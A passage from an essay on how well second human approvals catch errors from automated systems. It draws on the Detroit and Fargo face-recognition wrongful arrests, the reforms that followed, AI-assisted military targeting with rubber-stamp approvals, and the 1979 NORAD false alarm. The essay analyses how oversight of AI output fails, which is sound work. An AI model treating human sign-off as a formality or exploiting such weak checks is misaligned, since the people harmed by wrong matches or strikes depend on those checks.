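| Prosecutor | Authorised it | The same account |
| Magistrate | Signed the warrant | The same account |

Six officials and the victim therefore supported the identification, but few of their judgments were independent. According to a presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024), the second analyst reviews the results only after the first has found a possible candidate. Like the EU's Article 14(5), the 2019 directive did not require the second person to decide before learning the first person's answer.

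Some of the errors were in the match itself. The image was of low quality, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed the list of 73 candidates to one. The real suspect may not have been in the database, in which case all 73 were wrong. A reviewer who sees one candidate and is asked to confirm a resemblance may not consider that possibility. A better test would be to give the second examiner all 73 faces, with the option of rejecting every one.

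Other errors followed. The investigating officer had to find more evidence, and she obtained the victim's identification of Woodruff from a set of six photos. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff, explains why this was weak corroboration. An algorithm had selected Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, while police had chosen the other five photos by hand. A witness looking for the suspect would naturally be drawn to the lookalike, so the software's output shaped the victim's choice even if the victim had never heard of the software. The photo of Woodruff was also eight years old.

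The police had evidence they could have used to test the match. A man they arrested in the stolen car recognised the woman in an image as "Trinidad", a Facebook friend. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the officer had seen none on the woman in the video. The officer reviewed that record before requesting the warrant but left the tattoo out of the request. The judge did not consider the omission legally important, since the tattoo might have been small or hidden. But if the captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate saw only the written request, they could not have asked about the tattoo.

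The officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was pregnant and the suspect plainly was not. She told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and spoke to the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Several people could approve an arrest, but the officer who knew the case best had no quick way to stop one. Woodruff, who was having contractions, was held until that evening, and the charges stood for another 19 days.

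### Who was to blame, and what Detroit changed

Detroit's police chief at the time, James White, blamed embarrassingly poor police work and not the technology, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The investigation was poor, but police would not have investigated Woodruff without the false match. The steps that should have exposed the mistake made the case against her look stronger.

In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer, but called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". Levy did not decide whether face recognition had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's side chose not to argue that it had. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer said they planned to appeal.

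According to Insurance Journal (2023), White announced in 2023 that officers could no longer put images derived from face recognition in a lineup, and that two captains would have to review arrest warrants in such cases. Neither change would clearly have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because the lineup used a different photo of her from the one the search had found, and a second captain would have read the same incomplete request as the first.

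A settlement in June 2024 went further. It ended a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after an earlier false match. The terms, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), include these:

- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect.
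- An investigator who does not know which photo shows the suspect must present the photos one at a time.
- A match and a lineup identification are not enough for an arrest, which needs further independent evidence.
- Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or a warrant request in writing.
- Any warrant request must include the report on the match, and police must disclose features of the image that make the match less reliable.

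The requirements for other evidence matter most, because they would have forced someone to consider more than Woodruff's face. The two commanders' approval adds less if both read the same file. Under the settlement, a second examiner must still corroborate the first one's lead, but the first one's choice isn't hidden from the second. The court can enforce the terms until June 2028.

Since then, Detroit has used face recognition much less. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) lists 102 searches and 40 possible matches for 2023, and 27 searches and 15 possible matches for 2024. BridgeDetroit reported that the nine searches in 2025 produced one lead.

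These numbers are too small to show that the remaining checks work better. The 40 possible matches in 2023 led to one wrongful arrest that became public. At that rate, the 16 in the following two years would have led to fewer than one, even under the old rules. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions face recognition has led to. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

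Courts elsewhere may impose similar limits. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. Osorio still has to prove that this happened. The ruling does not address corroboration that itself depends on the match, as the lineup in Detroit did.

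### Military targets: what the public record contains

In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State* (2019), a US Marine targeting officer described the older way of working. In 2016 a small task force in Iraq spent several months preparing a strike on a complex of bunkers. The officer watched hours of drone footage that at least two other people had already watched, and copied images from it into a file for approval. The task force carried out 60 planned strikes in ten months. The officer found the work tedious and argued that AI should take over much of it, so that analysts could cover more and concentrate on judgment.

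AI has since made the search for targets far faster. The main American system, Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, and marks possible targets for commanders to consider. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are the system's capacity, not the number of strikes. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take more than 100 people a full eight-hour day.

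Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026), who reported the statement for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, noted that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI may be used in reaching them. A Defense Department directive also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

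Critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but doubt that this approval adds much. Manson described an army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information on why it had flagged each target. That is one person's experience, though code reviewers similarly grew more lenient with AI agents. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person deciding often lacks the time or information to challenge a recommendation.

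No reliable public figures show how many people approve an AI-suggested target in American operations, how long each of them spends on it, or how often a lawyer reviews it. The best-known figure on time comes from Israel. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The military has not released records that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since busy officers may not carry out the checks that the rules require.

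It is hard to establish whether AI caused a particular error. In February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Iran, killing at least 168 children according to Iranian state media. Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had contributed. Answering them would require records of what the system recommended, what the original images showed and who examined them. The strike is evidence of a terrible targeting failure, but without those records it doesn't show which safeguard failed.

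The longer-term evidence is also incomplete. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which increased. The increase doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the technology. Better records would help, but the Pentagon has been keeping fewer. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding for a database on civilian harm had ended, staff had left or been reassigned, and a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

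War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary on the Iran war, argues that armed forces cannot keep their existing form of oversight at this speed and should redesign it. It recommends that they agree which judgments must stay human and use AI to improve the checking as well. In a modest version, analysts could examine a random sample of approved targets from the original images, without the system's labels. This would take time away from other work, but it would give commanders an error rate, which they can't get from a log of approvals.

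### When a second reviewer did stop the error

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens in several American command centres, and fighter planes took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that fed the warning system. None had detected missiles, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

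The agreement between the command centres did not confirm the warning, because all their screens drew on the same computers. The officers caught the mistake by checking the original sensors. Nobody had decided to launch anything, so it is uncertain how close the false alarm came to causing a disaster. Still, it is a documented case of people overruling an automated warning that could have contributed to a decision to launch.

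A more recent refusal involved AI but only partly succeeded. While investigating a series of bank frauds in 2025, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran a photo from a fake identity card through face-recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. According to Lipps's lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Police in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating related frauds, obtained a warrant based on the match.

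Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports the explanation of Fargo's then police chief that detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run the bank's surveillance photos through the software. West Fargo had checked only the photo on the fake card the fraudster was carrying, so the detectives mistook a match to that photo for a match to the fraudster.

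Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, part of it also for unrelated probation violations. She was released after her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she had been in Tennessee. Fargo's police have acknowledged errors, but the court has not yet ruled on her claims.

West Fargo's officers seem to have exercised the independent judgment that Detroit's process lacked, but their refusal bound only their own department. The two departments formed what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which either could approve the action alone. If Fargo had been required to read West Fargo's reasons before requesting a warrant, the refusal might have prevented the arrest. Fargo has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of face-recognition leads.

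### Why prevented errors rarely become public

Lipps's case also shows how saves come to light. West Fargo's decision became news only because Fargo ignored it and Lipps sued. If Fargo had declined as well, Lipps might never have learned that the software had picked her out, and no lawsuit would have described the two refusals. Similarly, the false alarm of 1979 was hard to hide once aircraft had taken off. Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra reached the press because OpenAI had planned to release the model.

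Organisations have little reason to publicise a prevented error. Doing so reveals that someone proposed something dangerous, and may embarrass that person or invite questions about earlier decisions. Often nobody can prove it was an error, because the action never went ahead.

Failures are also underreported, but less severely. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because people can challenge a match only if they know about it. The Washington Post, in an investigation cited by the ACLU, obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition in 15 states and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants. The two figures can't be combined into an error rate, because they cover different places and years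 and neither is complete.

Case reports are good evidence of how a safeguard can fail, but these do not show how many bad payments Citibank's three-person rule had stopped or how many false matches Detroit's second examiners had rejected. Someone who read only the lawsuits might think second approvals are useless, while someone who read only an organisation's own success stories might overrate them.

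Confidential reporting can correct some of this imbalance. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A similar scheme for police examiners or bank staff would uncover many more mistakes caught in time than lawsuits do. It still could not measure how often such catches happen, because people choose what to report. To measure that, an organisation would need to record every refusal and approval and check a random sample of both.
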